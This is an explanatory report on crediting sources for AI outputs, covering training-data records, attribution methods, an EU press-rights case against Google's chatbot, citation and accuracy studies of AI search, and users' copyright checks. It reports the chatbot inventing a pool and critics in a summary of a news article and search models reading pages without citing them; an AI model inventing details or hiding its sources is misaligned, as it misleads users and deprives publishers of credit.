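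### Works that went into the system at all

A use acknowledgement names works because a developer used them in building or running the system, whatever their effect on one output. Wührl and colleagues consider this the easiest and cheapest kind of credit if everyone cooperates. It requires record-keeping instead of a search after each answer:

1. The developer records each work's address, author and licence when collecting it.
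2. Staff keep that record attached while they clean the data and remove duplicates. Otherwise they may delete the original and keep an anonymous copy.
3. They add the works used for later adjustments and for any other model whose output they train on. If they skipped those, a developer could hide a source by passing it through a second model.
4. The developer publishes the result as a list or, better, as an index that people can search.

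Some of this already exists for code. Each file in The Stack v2, an open collection used to train coding models, comes with a permanent identifier, the name of its repository, dates of changes and any licence that software detected. Gurioli and colleagues point out that anyone who finds a matching file can follow the identifier to its history and authors. A coding assistant trained only on this collection could therefore find the author and licence of the date function without anyone gathering new data.

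A plain list of training documents is less useful for general models. At fifty entries a page, OLMo's list would fill 64 million pages. A searchable index lets a novelist look up one book, but like any training list, it cannot connect the book to a particular answer. Being listed may be enough for contributors who only want public acknowledgement. Wührl and colleagues give the example of wiki contributors whose text helped train a language assistant, and who might be satisfied if the developer says it used their text.

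If a developer doesn't disclose its training data, outsiders can only test the model. They can enter the opening of an unpublished or paywalled text and see whether the model continues it, or check whether the model predicts a collection better in its original order than in a shuffled one. A positive result is good evidence that the material was used in training, although the model may have learned a famous passage from quotations elsewhere. A negative result shows little, because models cannot reproduce most of what they were trained on. Creators would also have to run these tests themselves and repeat them for every new model.

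### How one sentence can have three different sources

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the first Fresnel lens went into service at the Cordouan lighthouse in 1823. A historian's book on lighthouses explains how the lens came to be there, and a travel website later repeated the book's date in a single sentence.

Similarity search finds the travel website because its sentence is almost the same as the chatbot's. An influence function might rank a list of French lighthouses first. The list mentions Cordouan many times but never Fresnel, and Sindlinger and colleagues found passages of this kind near the top of their rankings. A use acknowledgement includes the website, the list and the historian's book, along with billions of other documents.

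All three results can be correct. The website resembles the output, the list shaped the model's predictions and the developer trained on the book. But none of the methods singles out the book, the source a careful reader would most want because it contains the evidence for the date. To find it, someone would have to notice that the website gives no evidence and look for an older or better-documented account.

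### Which rules each method can serve

The rules on credit require different facts, so a method that is good enough for one may be useless for another:

| Kind of attribution | Access needed | Rule it can help with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Similarity-based** | A searchable collection that contains the source | Infringement, licence notices, citations that support a claim | Whether the model copied the work, and whether copyright protects the shared part |
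| **Influence-based** | The model's parameters and training data | Evidence of copying when the similarity is weak | Whether the work supports the output or resembles it at all |
| **Use-based** | The developer's records | Public acknowledgement, and proof that the developer had the work | Which outputs, if any, drew on the work |

Infringement requires both copying and similarity in protected expression. A strong match in a similarity search is evidence of similarity, and the developer's records can show that the model was trained on the work, which makes independent creation much less plausible. Together, these are usually more persuasive than an influence score, especially when forty lines of code match down to the variable names. Influence might matter more when the output is only loosely similar, but the claimant must then also show that the shared elements are protected. A high influence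 score for a work that does not resemble the output would not prove infringement.

To write a licence notice, someone has to identify the exact work, its author and its licence. Finding a similar function in another project is not enough, because copying that project's MIT notice would credit the wrong programmer. Gurioli and colleagues therefore require access to the training collection, and author and licence data for every file in it. Their method cannot be used if the developer keeps the training data secret. A programmer could still search public repositories, but would miss any file that its author has since taken down.

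An academic citation can support a claim or credit an idea, and these purposes may require different works. Any reliable document that establishes a claim can support it, even one published after the model's training ended. To credit an idea, the writer has to find who published it first. Neither purpose requires proof that the cited work influenced the output, and the mathematicians who traced OpenAI's group theory result to earlier papers had none. Influence would matter if a university had to decide whether someone copied knowingly, but the user's prompts and notes would be far better evidence of that.

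Gurioli and colleagues separate finding a likely source from judging whether the reuse was plagiarism, because plagiarism depends on the setting. They offer their system only as evidence for that judgement.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

A company that wants to catch copied outputs needs software that decides whether an output has a source worth naming, and most outputs do not. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 outputs copy a source, which is close to the 1 percent that GitHub reported for longer matches in Copilot's suggestions. A detector catches 90 percent of the copies and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of everything else:

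| | Outputs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies a source** | 10 | 9 |
| **Does not copy** | 990 | about 20 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | about 29 |

Only 9 of the 29 alerts (31 percent) are right, even though the detector's two error rates sound low. If the system automatically credited a source after every alert, about two-thirds of the credits would name someone whose work the output didn't copy. One real copy would also go uncredited.

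The result depends heavily on how common copying is. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs were copies, the same detector would raise 108 alerts, 90 of them correct. A system that writes song lyrics on request may be closer to this case than one that drafts emails. If copying stays at 10 in 1,000, cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.2 percent, would leave about 11 alerts, 9 of them correct. Reducing false alarms therefore helps much more here than catching the one copy the detector misses.

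Twenty-nine alerts may still be manageable if a person reviews them. At ten minutes each, they would take about five hours, while checking all 1,000 outputs would take almost a week of nonstop work. But this is easier for companies with staff to do the checking. A single programmer who sees a warning that is usually wrong will probably learn to ignore it.

Published benchmarks rarely report the false-alarm rate required for this calculation. Recall@10 measures how often the right document appears in the first ten results when a right document exists. A system that always returns ten documents can score well on it and still return ten irrelevant ones for an original poem. The 77.2 percent in *DataDignity* is therefore little evidence of how often the scorer would name a source for an output that has no particular source. Before using such a system for automatic credit, a developer would have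 to test it on outputs of that kind and set a minimum score for showing a document.

### Which candidates to show

A search may also find too many sources. Hundreds of documents can contain the same fact or phrase, and few users will look past the first three. Wührl and colleagues propose four principles for choosing among the sources.

A search for sources would first leave out material too common to need credit, such as "time is money". OLMoTrace does something similar by favouring stretches of uncommon words. It multiplies together the frequencies of all the words in a stretch, so six words that each make up a thousandth of the training data give a value of one in a billion billion. This is quick to compute, but it treats words as if they occurred independently. It therefore rates a cliché made of unusual words as rare, even if the cliché appears on thousands of pages, and rates a striking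 sentence made of plain words as common. It would be better to count how many independent authors used the whole phrase, after removing copies of the same page.

Among close matches, Wührl and colleagues prefer the oldest. Without that rule, people could earn credit by posting many copies of other people's work. Age is a sensible guide for the date function. Other projects may have copied it without its notice, but each repository's change history can show who had the code first. Web pages are harder to date, because a site may have changed its address or put a new date on an old article, and a scanned book from 1950 may have reached the web last. For a reader checking a fact, the oldest document can also be the wrong one if later research has corrected it.

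The third principle is shared context. A borrowed plot twist deserves more credit if the new story also follows the same arc as the old one, because the output is then more likely to compete with the original. This makes sense for fiction and for payments, but it would work badly for scholarship, where a biologist who borrows a method from economics owes the economist a citation because the two contexts have little in common.

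If too many candidates are left after these steps, Wührl and colleagues would choose at random. They worry that a company could otherwise sell the top places as advertising or change a secret ranking formula at will. Random choice is fair among equal candidates, but it has to come after the other steps. OLMoTrace samples ten documents at random for each phrase before ranking them, so if a phrase occurs in 500 documents, the original has only a 2 percent chance of being fetched for that phrase.

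Because these principles can conflict, Wührl and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the rules for each kind of use. They would first agree on who has a stake and what the credit should achieve, then on what to credit and how to rank it. Programmers might ask for credit when a model reuses an algorithm, and novelists when it borrows a narrative structure. This approach realistically accounts for how much these groups differ, but users are numerous and poorly organised, so the result may mostly reflect what publishers and AI companies want. Existing rules also limit what negotiation can settle. Even if all the parties accept a ranking, it does not satisfy the MIT licence if it shows a popular copy of the date function without the notice written by the function's author.

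## Whether citing a source makes an AI answer lawful

An AI system that fetches a web page while answering can link to it, which is much easier than tracing a source in its training data. But a link, like any other credit, doesn't give the developer permission to use the page. In November 2026 an adviser to the EU's highest court proposed two tests for when such answers infringe a news publisher's rights, and neither depends on whether the chatbot named its source.

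### The steps from fetching to linking

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a story that a local news site published that morning. The system answers in five steps, which raise different questions under EU law:

1. It fetches the article. If it gets round a paywall to do so, the access may be unlawful before the chatbot has written a word.
2. It copies the text, or extracts from it, into the model's input. The user never sees this copy, but it may still count as a reproduction.
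3. The model generates an answer. If the wording follows the article closely, the answer may be another reproduction.
4. The provider displays the answer. Regularly showing users a publisher's wording may also infringe the separate right to make an article available to the public.
5. The software adds a link. EU law generally lets anyone link to an article that is freely available online.

The link is therefore the step least likely to need permission, and it comes after all the copying.

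Developers produce these links in different ways. Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* explains that Anthropic's Claude splits fetched material into numbered chunks and cites the numbers of the chunks that support a claim. Those numbers then become clickable links. Models from the developer Pleias write the supporting quotation themselves, so it may not match the source exactly. With either method, a system can draw on several sources and list only one.

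### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

*Like Company v Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which covers the area around Lake Balaton. Anyone can read its articles for free. Its advertising revenue is proportional to the number of visitors, according to the *Summary of the Request for a Preliminary Ruling*.

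On 21 July 2023 balatonkornyeke.hu reported that Kozsó, a well-known Hungarian singer, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton, which he had dreamed of doing for more than 20 years. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), an unknown user later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. The chatbot described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, which would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It added that critics doubted the animals would settle in and expected the building work to damage the surroundings.

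The article mentioned no pool, dimensions or critics. The invented figures are also inconsistent, since a full pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Because the user had asked about a particular article, anyone reading the answer would have taken these details for the site's own reporting.

Like Company sued Google in Hungary, alleging that Google's chatbot, first called Bard and later Gemini, had continuously infringed the company's rights between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. According to Nasz Dziennik's *UE/ Opinia rzecznika TSUE* (2026), the company argued that the chatbot's answer was so complete that the user had no need to visit its site, and that it lost traffic and advertising income as a result.

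The company relies on the press publishers' right rather than on copyright in the articles. The EU created this right in 2019, in Article 15 of Directive 2019/790. It lets publishers in the EU control how internet services copy their press publications and make them available online. The right lasts about two years and does not cover links, single words or very short extracts.

### The Advocate General's tests

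An Advocate General proposes a solution to a case before the judges deliberate. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) describes two related complaints from publishers: that chatbots use articles their operators scraped without permission or payment, and that the resulting summaries may replace the articles.

His tests roughly match these complaints. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, a chatbot's use of an article may infringe the publisher's right to control copying in either of these situations:

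- The chatbot gained access unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

The right protects the publisher's investment in producing an article but does not cover the facts in it, so any chatbot may report that Kozsó wants dolphins at Lake Balaton. However, Rijo reports that Szpunar rejects the idea that paraphrasing alone is enough to put an answer outside the law's reach.

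An answer meets the test for reuse only if it contains recognisable expression from the article and replaces the article for the reader. An answer that gives a football score may leave a reader with no reason to open the match report, but it takes only a fact. Quoting a distinctive sentence from a long investigation reuses recognisable expression, but most readers would still need to read the investigation. A retelling that keeps the article's structure and most of its phrasing could meet both requirements. A chatbot would normally infringe the separate right of making available only if it reused the expression systematically.

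Google argued that publishers who leave their articles openly accessible implicitly agree to this use, but Szpunar disagreed. Schrepel (2026) explains in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* that Google uses the same bots to index pages for search and to collect material for its chatbot. A publisher that blocks them may therefore affect how its site appears in search results. That is a good reason not to treat an open website as consent, because the publisher may only want people to find it.

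A chatbot provider might also blame the user, who chose the question. Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if infringing uses are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent them. A single near-copy that got past good safeguards might therefore not be enough to make the provider responsible. Schrepel notes that, in Szpunar's view, Google seems to have appropriate measures in place.

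Szpunar also thinks that Like Company's own example probably does not infringe. The site had no paywall to bypass. The chatbot made up the details about the pool and the critics, which may help Google on this claim, because those details cannot have reproduced the wording of an article that never mentioned them.

The opinion does not bind the Court. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists a hearing on 10 March 2026 and the opinion on 3 November, but no judgment. The judges had apparently not ruled by 5 December. Once they rule, the Hungarian court will have to apply their answers to the dolphin article.

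### What a link changes

Adding a link would rarely change the result under either test. If a chatbot bypasses a paywall, linking to the article does not make the access lawful. If an answer retells an article so fully that readers don't need the original, a link does not stop it from replacing the article. If the chatbot takes only facts from an open page, the answer passes both tests even without a link, although the reporter goes uncredited.

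| How the chatbot used the article | Without a link | With a link |
|---|---|---|
| Took only facts from an open page | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| Closely retold an open page, replacing it | May infringe | May infringe |
| Got round a paywall, then reported only facts | May infringe | May infringe |

A developer could give a short answer and link to the article for the rest. Such an answer is less likely to replace the article because it is brief and leaves something out. A complete retelling could still replace the article, even with the same link.

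The link can still help a provider meet the naming condition of the quotation exception or the credit terms of a CC BY licence, and the UK's rule on Google search separately requires clear credit. The publisher can also use it to see which page to compare with the answer. In the United States, where publishers have no equivalent of the EU press right, fair use depends partly on whether an answer harms the market for the original. A link might reduce that harm if enough people followed it.

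### How often answers cite the pages they use

AI systems that search the web don't always cite the pages they find. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Disclosures Project, a research group at the Social Science Research Council, examined 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. The answers came from LMArena, a website where users compare two models' answers to the same question. For each answer, the researchers compared the pages in the search log with the pages it cited. They left out citations that didn't lead to a page or pointed to pages missing from the log.

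| | OpenAI (GPT-4o) | Google (Gemini) | Perplexity (Sonar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers examined | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Answers with no page visits in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Median pages read | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Thirty percent of the answers cited nothing. Gemini wrote more than half of these but only about a sixth of all the answers. OpenAI's logs record two pages read and two cited, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that the logs leave out most of the pages its answers don't cite. If so, nobody outside the company can tell how many pages the models used.

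Strauss and colleagues' best evidence comes from pairs of models that answered the same question. For each additional page read, citations rose by 0.19 to 0.45, depending on the model. They conclude that credit is missing because of how companies design their systems, not because of technical limits. This is convincing for retrieved pages, since the software already has their addresses.

The study is less convincing when it calls every uncited page "exploitation". It treats all the pages in a log as relevant, but a system may open ten pages, find six of them useless and rightly cite four. It also counts answers written without any search as exploitation, even though a request for a poem may not need a source. The study collected its answers through the companies' programming interfaces, so consumer apps may have displayed links differently, and developers have since replaced these models.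 The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products, but the differences between companies show how much design can matter.

### Whether the cited pages support the claims

A citation is of little use if the page doesn't support the claim. Strauss and colleagues did not check for such support, but Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) did in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a study of the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending US searches and received 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

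The cited pages supported 89 percent of the claims. None of the pages addressed 7.0 percent of the claims, a page contradicted 2.7 percent, and the pages conflicted with each other on 1.4 percent. In one error, an overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although according to a cited page the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The average overview contained about 13 claims, so a typical one would have one or two without proper support.

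People who checked 100 of the language model's verdicts agreed with 98, so marking errors are unlikely to explain the result. But the software could not read pages on social platforms, and YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five most frequently cited sites. Some claims marked unsupported may have had support there, and a claim can be true even if it is unsupported.

The scoring also made the overviews look better, because a claim passed if any cited page supported it, and overviews cited a median of eight pages. A reader who clicks only the nearest link may therefore find support for fewer than the reported 89 percent of claims.

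Google can't prevent these errors just by choosing better sources. Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of the cited sites and how accurately the overviews represented them. The cited sites were already more credible, on average, than those in the ordinary results on the same page.

### Whether links bring visitors

Like Company's complaint is ultimately about visitors. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested how overviews affect clicks with 1,065 people in the United States. Participants used a Chrome extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension left Google search unchanged for one randomly chosen group and hid the overviews from another.

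When a search triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on unpaid results per search, 38 percent fewer than the 0.61 made by people for whom the extension had hidden it. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Both groups searched about equally often and rated their search experience about the same.

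In a later summary with revised figures, Agarwal and Sen put the fall at 39.8 percent. Searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5 percent. Links inside the overviews drew only about 8 percent of all clicks.

The experiment compared showing overviews with showing none. It did not test overviews with and without links, so it cannot show how many visits the links add. The 8 percent suggests that the links recover only a small part of the loss. The participants also used desktop computers, and people on phones may behave differently.

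AI search summaries may reduce visits even to sites that sell no advertising, such as Wikipedia. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimated that the English Wikipedia articles in its comparison would lose about 1.2 billion visits from search if the measured effect lasted a year. Agarwal and Sen point out that the study compared English articles with versions in other languages, so some other change during the same period could have affected the result. Their own study largely avoids this problem by using random assignment. Wikipedia doesn't depend on advertising clicks, but it recruits volunteers and donors from among its readers, so losing visits could still harm it.

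### Whether a link is a fair return

Publishers say search engines used to copy their pages in exchange for sending them readers, and that AI answers use the pages but send fewer readers. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6 percent of the pages that AI overviews cited, so a lost visit often means lost income. Google loses less, because overviews did not reduce clicks on sponsored results in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

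Some publishers' reported losses are large, but AI answers may have caused only part of them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21 percent of its staff. AI Overviews cannot have caused the whole decline, because Google did not introduce them to the US public until May 2024.

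Developers can reply that no publisher has a right to visitors. A newspaper cannot charge people who learn its news from a friend, and Szpunar would leave chatbots free to report the facts. He also thinks chatbot answers may work alongside the press as well as compete with it. Google also claims that the people who still click through from pages with overviews are more valuable visitors. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long such visitors stayed or how quickly they left, which counts against that claim.

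The developers' legal point is sound, but it doesn't make the exchange fair. Whether a link is a fair return for content depends partly on whether publishers can refuse the exchange. Szpunar believes his tests would leave publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. A ruling against Google could force it to pay fees for the content, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026).

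Schrepel doubts that publishers can bargain this well. A publisher that blocks Google's bots risks losing readers from ordinary search, while a chatbot that loses one news site can use another. Schrepel counts 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source, and finds no reference to the five competition authorities that have studied the relationship between publishers and Google. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) offers some support for these doubts, finding that publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost traffic overall, possibly because chatbots then mentioned them less often.

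Schrepel's argument is strongest for small sites such as balatonkornyeke.hu, whose stories a rival can easily report. A publisher with exclusive reporting or a specialist archive is harder to replace and may be able to demand payment as well as a link.

Regulators could let publishers keep their pages out of AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search. That would give publishers more control, but Agarwal and Sen doubt that it would bring many readers back. Google could still build an AI overview from other sites and place it above the publisher's result. A publisher that opted out might therefore lose its credit in the overview without gaining visits.

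## What users must check when an AI names a source

Someone who only reads a chatbot's answer can ignore the source it names, but anyone who plans to publish the answer, sell it or build it into a product may first have to find out whether the named work limits what they can do. The checks and permissions this requires are called rights clearance, and the time, money and skill they take are the due-diligence burden.

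Suppose a programmer at a company that sells route-planning software accepts forty lines from a coding assistant, which reports that they match a file under version 3 of the GPL. Meanwhile a designer generates a picture of a heron landing on a frozen canal for a festival poster, and the image tool names a CC BY photograph that the picture resembles. Both have to work through the same questions:

| Question | Code matched to a GPL file | Picture resembling a CC BY photograph |
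|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist and match? | Open the file and compare it with all forty lines | Find the photograph and put the two pictures side by side |
| Did the output take protected expression? | Set aside what the task dictates and look at what is left | Ignore the heron and the ice, and compare framing, light and pose |
| Who owns the source, and under what licence? | Read the file's header as well as the project's licence | Make sure the person who uploaded the photograph also took it |
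| Does the licence fit the planned use? | No, if the company keeps its source code secret | Yes, with a proper credit |
| Does an exception apply? | Doubtful, because the code does the same job in a commercial product | Doubtful, because the poster does not comment on the photograph |
| Ask permission or rewrite? | Rewrite the function | Neither, if the designer gives the credit |
| What should the user record? | The link, the file's version, its licence and the replacement code | The link, the licence, the credit and both pictures |

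### Where the checks get difficult

GitHub compares about 150 characters of a Copilot suggestion and its surrounding code with an index of public repositories, so a reported match may cover only four or five lines of a forty-line suggestion. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, and a link can lead to a file that its author has since moved or deleted. The search also leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere, so a suggestion without a match may still be a copy.

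Tools that search the wider web find more candidate sources, but most are of little use. Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues (2025), in *CodeGenLink*, had Copilot write code for about 200 Java and Python tasks, then asked a language model to find web pages with similar code. Two of the researchers independently judged every link. They rated 14 of 263 links highly relevant on one set of tasks and 29 of 278 on the other. Filtering out pages whose code was too different helped a lot, and at the strictest setting for copied sequences, every remaining link was relevant. But the researchers had no list of the code's real origins, so nobody knows how many true sources such a filter discards.

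Deciding whether the output copied protected expression is the hardest step. GitHub demonstrates its matching feature with FizzBuzz, a counting exercise that beginners write in a few nearly identical lines. A sample log lists one matching file under GPL version 3 and another with no licence found. A cautious programmer could spend an hour on those two entries, although copyright probably protects little or nothing in such a standard solution. In the heron example, by contrast, the photographer may own a distinctive combination of angle, light and moment, though not the idea of a heron on ice. Two sensible people could disagree about whether the new picture copies that combination.

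Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, argues that users have no feasible general way to tell whether an output infringes. That is right when the tool names no source. If it does name one, the user can at least compare the output with that source, though a judge may disagree with the user's conclusion.

Software can help find the licence. Bifolco and colleagues' tool found one for 240 of its 541 links, or 44 percent, but got 17 of those wrong, often because it picked up the licence of a web page instead of the licence of the code on it. Many of the other links led to blogs and tutorials with no clear terms, so the programmer has to investigate those. Even a clear licence gives no permission if the person who granted it didn't own the work. If someone uploaded another person's heron photograph and marked it CC BY, the designer has no permission from the photographer.

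Whether the GPL file causes trouble depends on what the company does with its program. If it only runs the program on its own servers, it could usually keep the forty lines. For minor parts of a product, *DevLicOps* (Sharma, Wright and colleagues, 2025), a guide for managers of software teams, suggests another option, publishing the affected module under the GPL. This is safe only if the module is separate enough that the licence doesn't also cover the rest of the product, and it may take a lawyer to decide that.

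The CC BY photograph is much easier, because the licence allows commercial use and changes as long as the designer gives the required credit. Creative Commons forbids credit that suggests endorsement, so the designer can write "Adapted from a photograph by" but not "in partnership with".

Copyright exceptions are an unreliable substitute for a licence here. Sharma and colleagues warn that fair use may not protect users whose output matches protected code, even if it protects the developer who trained the model.

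If the programmer wants permission instead, they may need it from every contributor to the GPL file, since each may own part of it, and one refusal or unanswered email can end the attempt. Rewriting forty lines is usually quicker. Changing a few names is unlikely to be enough, because copyright can also cover the code's structure, but it would get the code past Copilot's check, which does not look for matches in suggestions that a user has altered. The safest rewrite comes from a colleague who has never opened the GPL file and works only from a description of what the function must do.

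Good records let the company show later what it knew and why it acted. Sharma and colleagues recommend linking each flagged piece of code to its replacement, the scanner's report, the date and the developer responsible. For academic work, *So what if I used GenAI?* (Ginde, 2024) proposes a checklist that also covers the tool's name and version, the parts of the research it helped with, and whether the licences are compatible.

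### What a user risks in the United States

Copyright infringement in the United States does not require intent. Under section 501(a) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, anyone who violates an owner's exclusive rights is an infringer, with no exemption for people who did not know. The owner still has to prove copying, but a programmer accused of copying a GPL-licensed file cannot simply answer that they didn't know the file. National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026) cites a ruling that a person can infringe by copying from a third party who copied the original. An AI model might be such a third party.

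When that article appeared in March 2026, no court had directly decided whether users are liable for infringing AI outputs. A user's best argument may be that direct infringement requires a volitional act. Courts developed this rule for automated systems. In a case about remote video recorders, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, attributed that act to the person who presses the button. On its face, this suggests that the user of an AI system is the one who infringes. However, the U.S. Copyright Office has compared prompting an AI system to giving an artist general instructions. If users have too little control over an output to be its authors, they may also have too little control to be responsible for what it copies.

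That argument is reasonable for the picture that appears on the designer's screen. It is much weaker for the posters, because printing and distributing copies are separate acts reserved for the copyright owner, and the designer chooses to do both. The argument also fails if the designer asked for a copy of the photograph.

An owner who wins can claim actual losses plus the infringer's profits from the copying, or can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Section 504 of the U.S. Code sets the amounts for each work:

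| Infringer's state of mind | Award per work | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither wilful nor innocent | $750 to $30,000 | Nobody |
| Wilful | Up to $150,000 | The owner |
| Innocent, with no reason to suspect infringement | As low as $200 | The infringer |

The award depends on the number of works, not the number of copies. If the company sells its program to 10,000 customers, the GPL file's author can still claim only one award for that work. Several files from one project may also count as a single work, because the statute treats all parts of a compilation as one work. These damages are therefore more predictable than those under section 1202, where courts count violations.

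Within each range, the judge or jury has wide discretion. Revision Legal's *Statutory Damages Under Copyright Law* quotes a federal appeals ruling that allows courts to consider what the infringer saved or earned, what the owner lost, and whether the infringer acted wilfully, knowingly or innocently. If a company read the match report and shipped the code anyway, that would be valuable evidence for the owner that the infringement was knowing or wilful.

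The innocence reduction is harder to get than the table suggests. Under section 401(d) of the U.S. Code, a court gives no weight to a plea of innocence if the defendant had access to published copies with a proper copyright notice. The GPL file probably has such a notice at the top. An owner could argue that the programmer had access even without a link, since anyone can open a public repository, but a link in the programmer's own log makes that argument far easier. However, the court must waive all statutory damages for employees of non-profit schools, libraries and archives, and for public broadcasters, if they reasonably believed that certain uses were fair.

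Statutory damages are unavailable for many works. Section 412 bars them, along with lawyers' fees, if the infringement began before the owner registered the work with the Copyright Office, unless the owner registered within three months of first publication. Suppose the heron photographer posted the picture in 2024 and, like many hobbyists, never registered it. The photographer could claim only a lost fee and any poster profits attributable to the picture, which may be less than the cost of hiring a lawyer. A court could still order the festival to take its posters down.

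Like American courts, French courts can find infringement without proof of intent, but French law sets no fixed range of damages per work and requires no registration. The court assesses the owner's loss, the harm to the author's moral rights and the infringer's profits. Sharma and colleagues report that in 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay more than €900,000 for breaching the GPL. That case did not concern AI output, but it shows that an author can win a large sum without statutory damages. Samuelson and Wheatland, two American legal scholars, call the United States an outlier for letting owners choose such damages. In France, a match report doesn't move the user from one fixed range of damages to another, and an author who never registered a work can pose a greater legal risk than in the United States.

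### Whether credit creates the burden or reveals it

In *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) want lists of credits to be short because, in many settings, each credited document "increases the end user's costs", for instance by requiring due diligence or a licence. They study a definition under which a system may leave a document uncredited only if its output would have been about as likely without that document. Crediting the entire database every time would satisfy the definition, but the user would then have thousands of documents to check. Cohen and Zhang do not measure the cost of each entry.

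*Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (Livni, Moran and colleagues, 2024), which introduced that definition, describes the same checks as a benefit. If a system names its influences, users can inspect them, make sure the use is legal, and pay or ask permission where necessary. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) suggests using accurate attribution scores to estimate how likely an output is to infringe.

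One reply to Cohen and Zhang is that the risk exists whether or not anyone sees it. If two companies ship the same forty lines and the lines infringe, both companies infringe, even if only one has a match report. The company with the report can replace the lines in an afternoon, while the other may find out during an audit or when a buyer inspects its code before a takeover. By then other parts of the product may depend on those lines, and customers will have copies. This reply is convincing when the lines truly match protected code.

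The reply is incomplete because a match report also changes what the user knows. A company that has the report can hardly claim innocence, and if it does nothing, it risks a finding of wilfulness, which raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000. Companies can avoid most of that extra risk, since it falls mainly on those that ignore a warning. A company that compares the code, honestly concludes that the shared lines are unprotected and records why is in a far better position, even if a judge later disagrees.

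According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), the agent, which writes code in the background without supervision, highlights matches with public code in its session logs. A company can set other Copilot products to block suggestions that match public code, but the agent does not support blocking and will write the code anyway, so somebody has to read the logs. If nobody does, the logged matches add legal exposure without any practical benefit, because the code's owner may argue that the company had every reason to know about the copying, and a court might well agree.

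Once the programmer has opened the GPL file to check it, any claim to have written a later version independently is much harder to believe. A careful company therefore gives the rewrite to someone else. The programmer may even have to stay away from similar functions for a while.

False matches are the strongest support for Cohen and Zhang. A FizzBuzz alert reveals no real risk, so the credit wastes the time users spend on it. Under their definition, the same could happen with a document that supplied only a fact. The system would have to credit the document because the output depends on it, but nobody needs a licence to repeat a fact. A lawyer would know this, but many users would not, and some would pay for a licence they don't need or delete a lawful paragraph.

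Company policy can require work even when an alert is obviously harmless. Sharma and colleagues advise auditing every flagged piece of code by hand, and they recommend that risk-averse companies discard flagged code altogether. A company that follows this advice spends the time regardless of what copyright law requires. But Sharma and colleagues also cite a survey in which 60 percent of organisations had no formal process for assessing AI-generated code. In those organisations, alerts may be logged and never read.

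### A worked example of the time involved

We found no study that timed these checks. Sharma and colleagues rate the continuing effort as low for writing a policy, medium for automated scanning and training, and high for manual audits and a legal team, but they give no hours or prices. The closest measurement we found is for contract review. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024), junior lawyers took an average of 56 minutes to review a contract. This is at best a rough guide to how long a lawyer would take on a licence check, which involves comparing two pieces of code rather than reading many clauses.

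A rough estimate is still possible for a company with 20 programmers. Apart from the match rate, every input below is an assumption:

| Item | Assumption | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted suggestions | 25 per programmer on each of 20 working days | 10,000 |
| Reported matches | 1 percent of suggestions | 100 |
| Checking and recording | 10 minutes per match | 16.7 hours |
| Rewriting | 10 percent of matches, 2 hours each | 20 hours |
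| **All work** | | **36.7 hours** |

That is a little under two hours a month for each programmer, or 13 seconds per accepted suggestion. Most software companies would find this a nuisance but not a reason to give up the tool.

The same figures help show how much of the burden comes from crediting sources. Checking and replacing the ten matches that lead to a rewrite takes 21.7 hours. Checking the other 90 takes 15 hours, about 41 percent of the total. If only those ten matches have a real legal problem, the copying made the 21.7 hours of work necessary to stay within the law, and the alerts added the other 15. A better filter would reduce only those 15 hours.

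If a lawyer spent 56 minutes on every match, as in the contract study, the monthly total would triple to about 113 hours. Companies therefore have good reason to let programmers dismiss the FizzBuzz cases and send only the doubtful ones to a lawyer.

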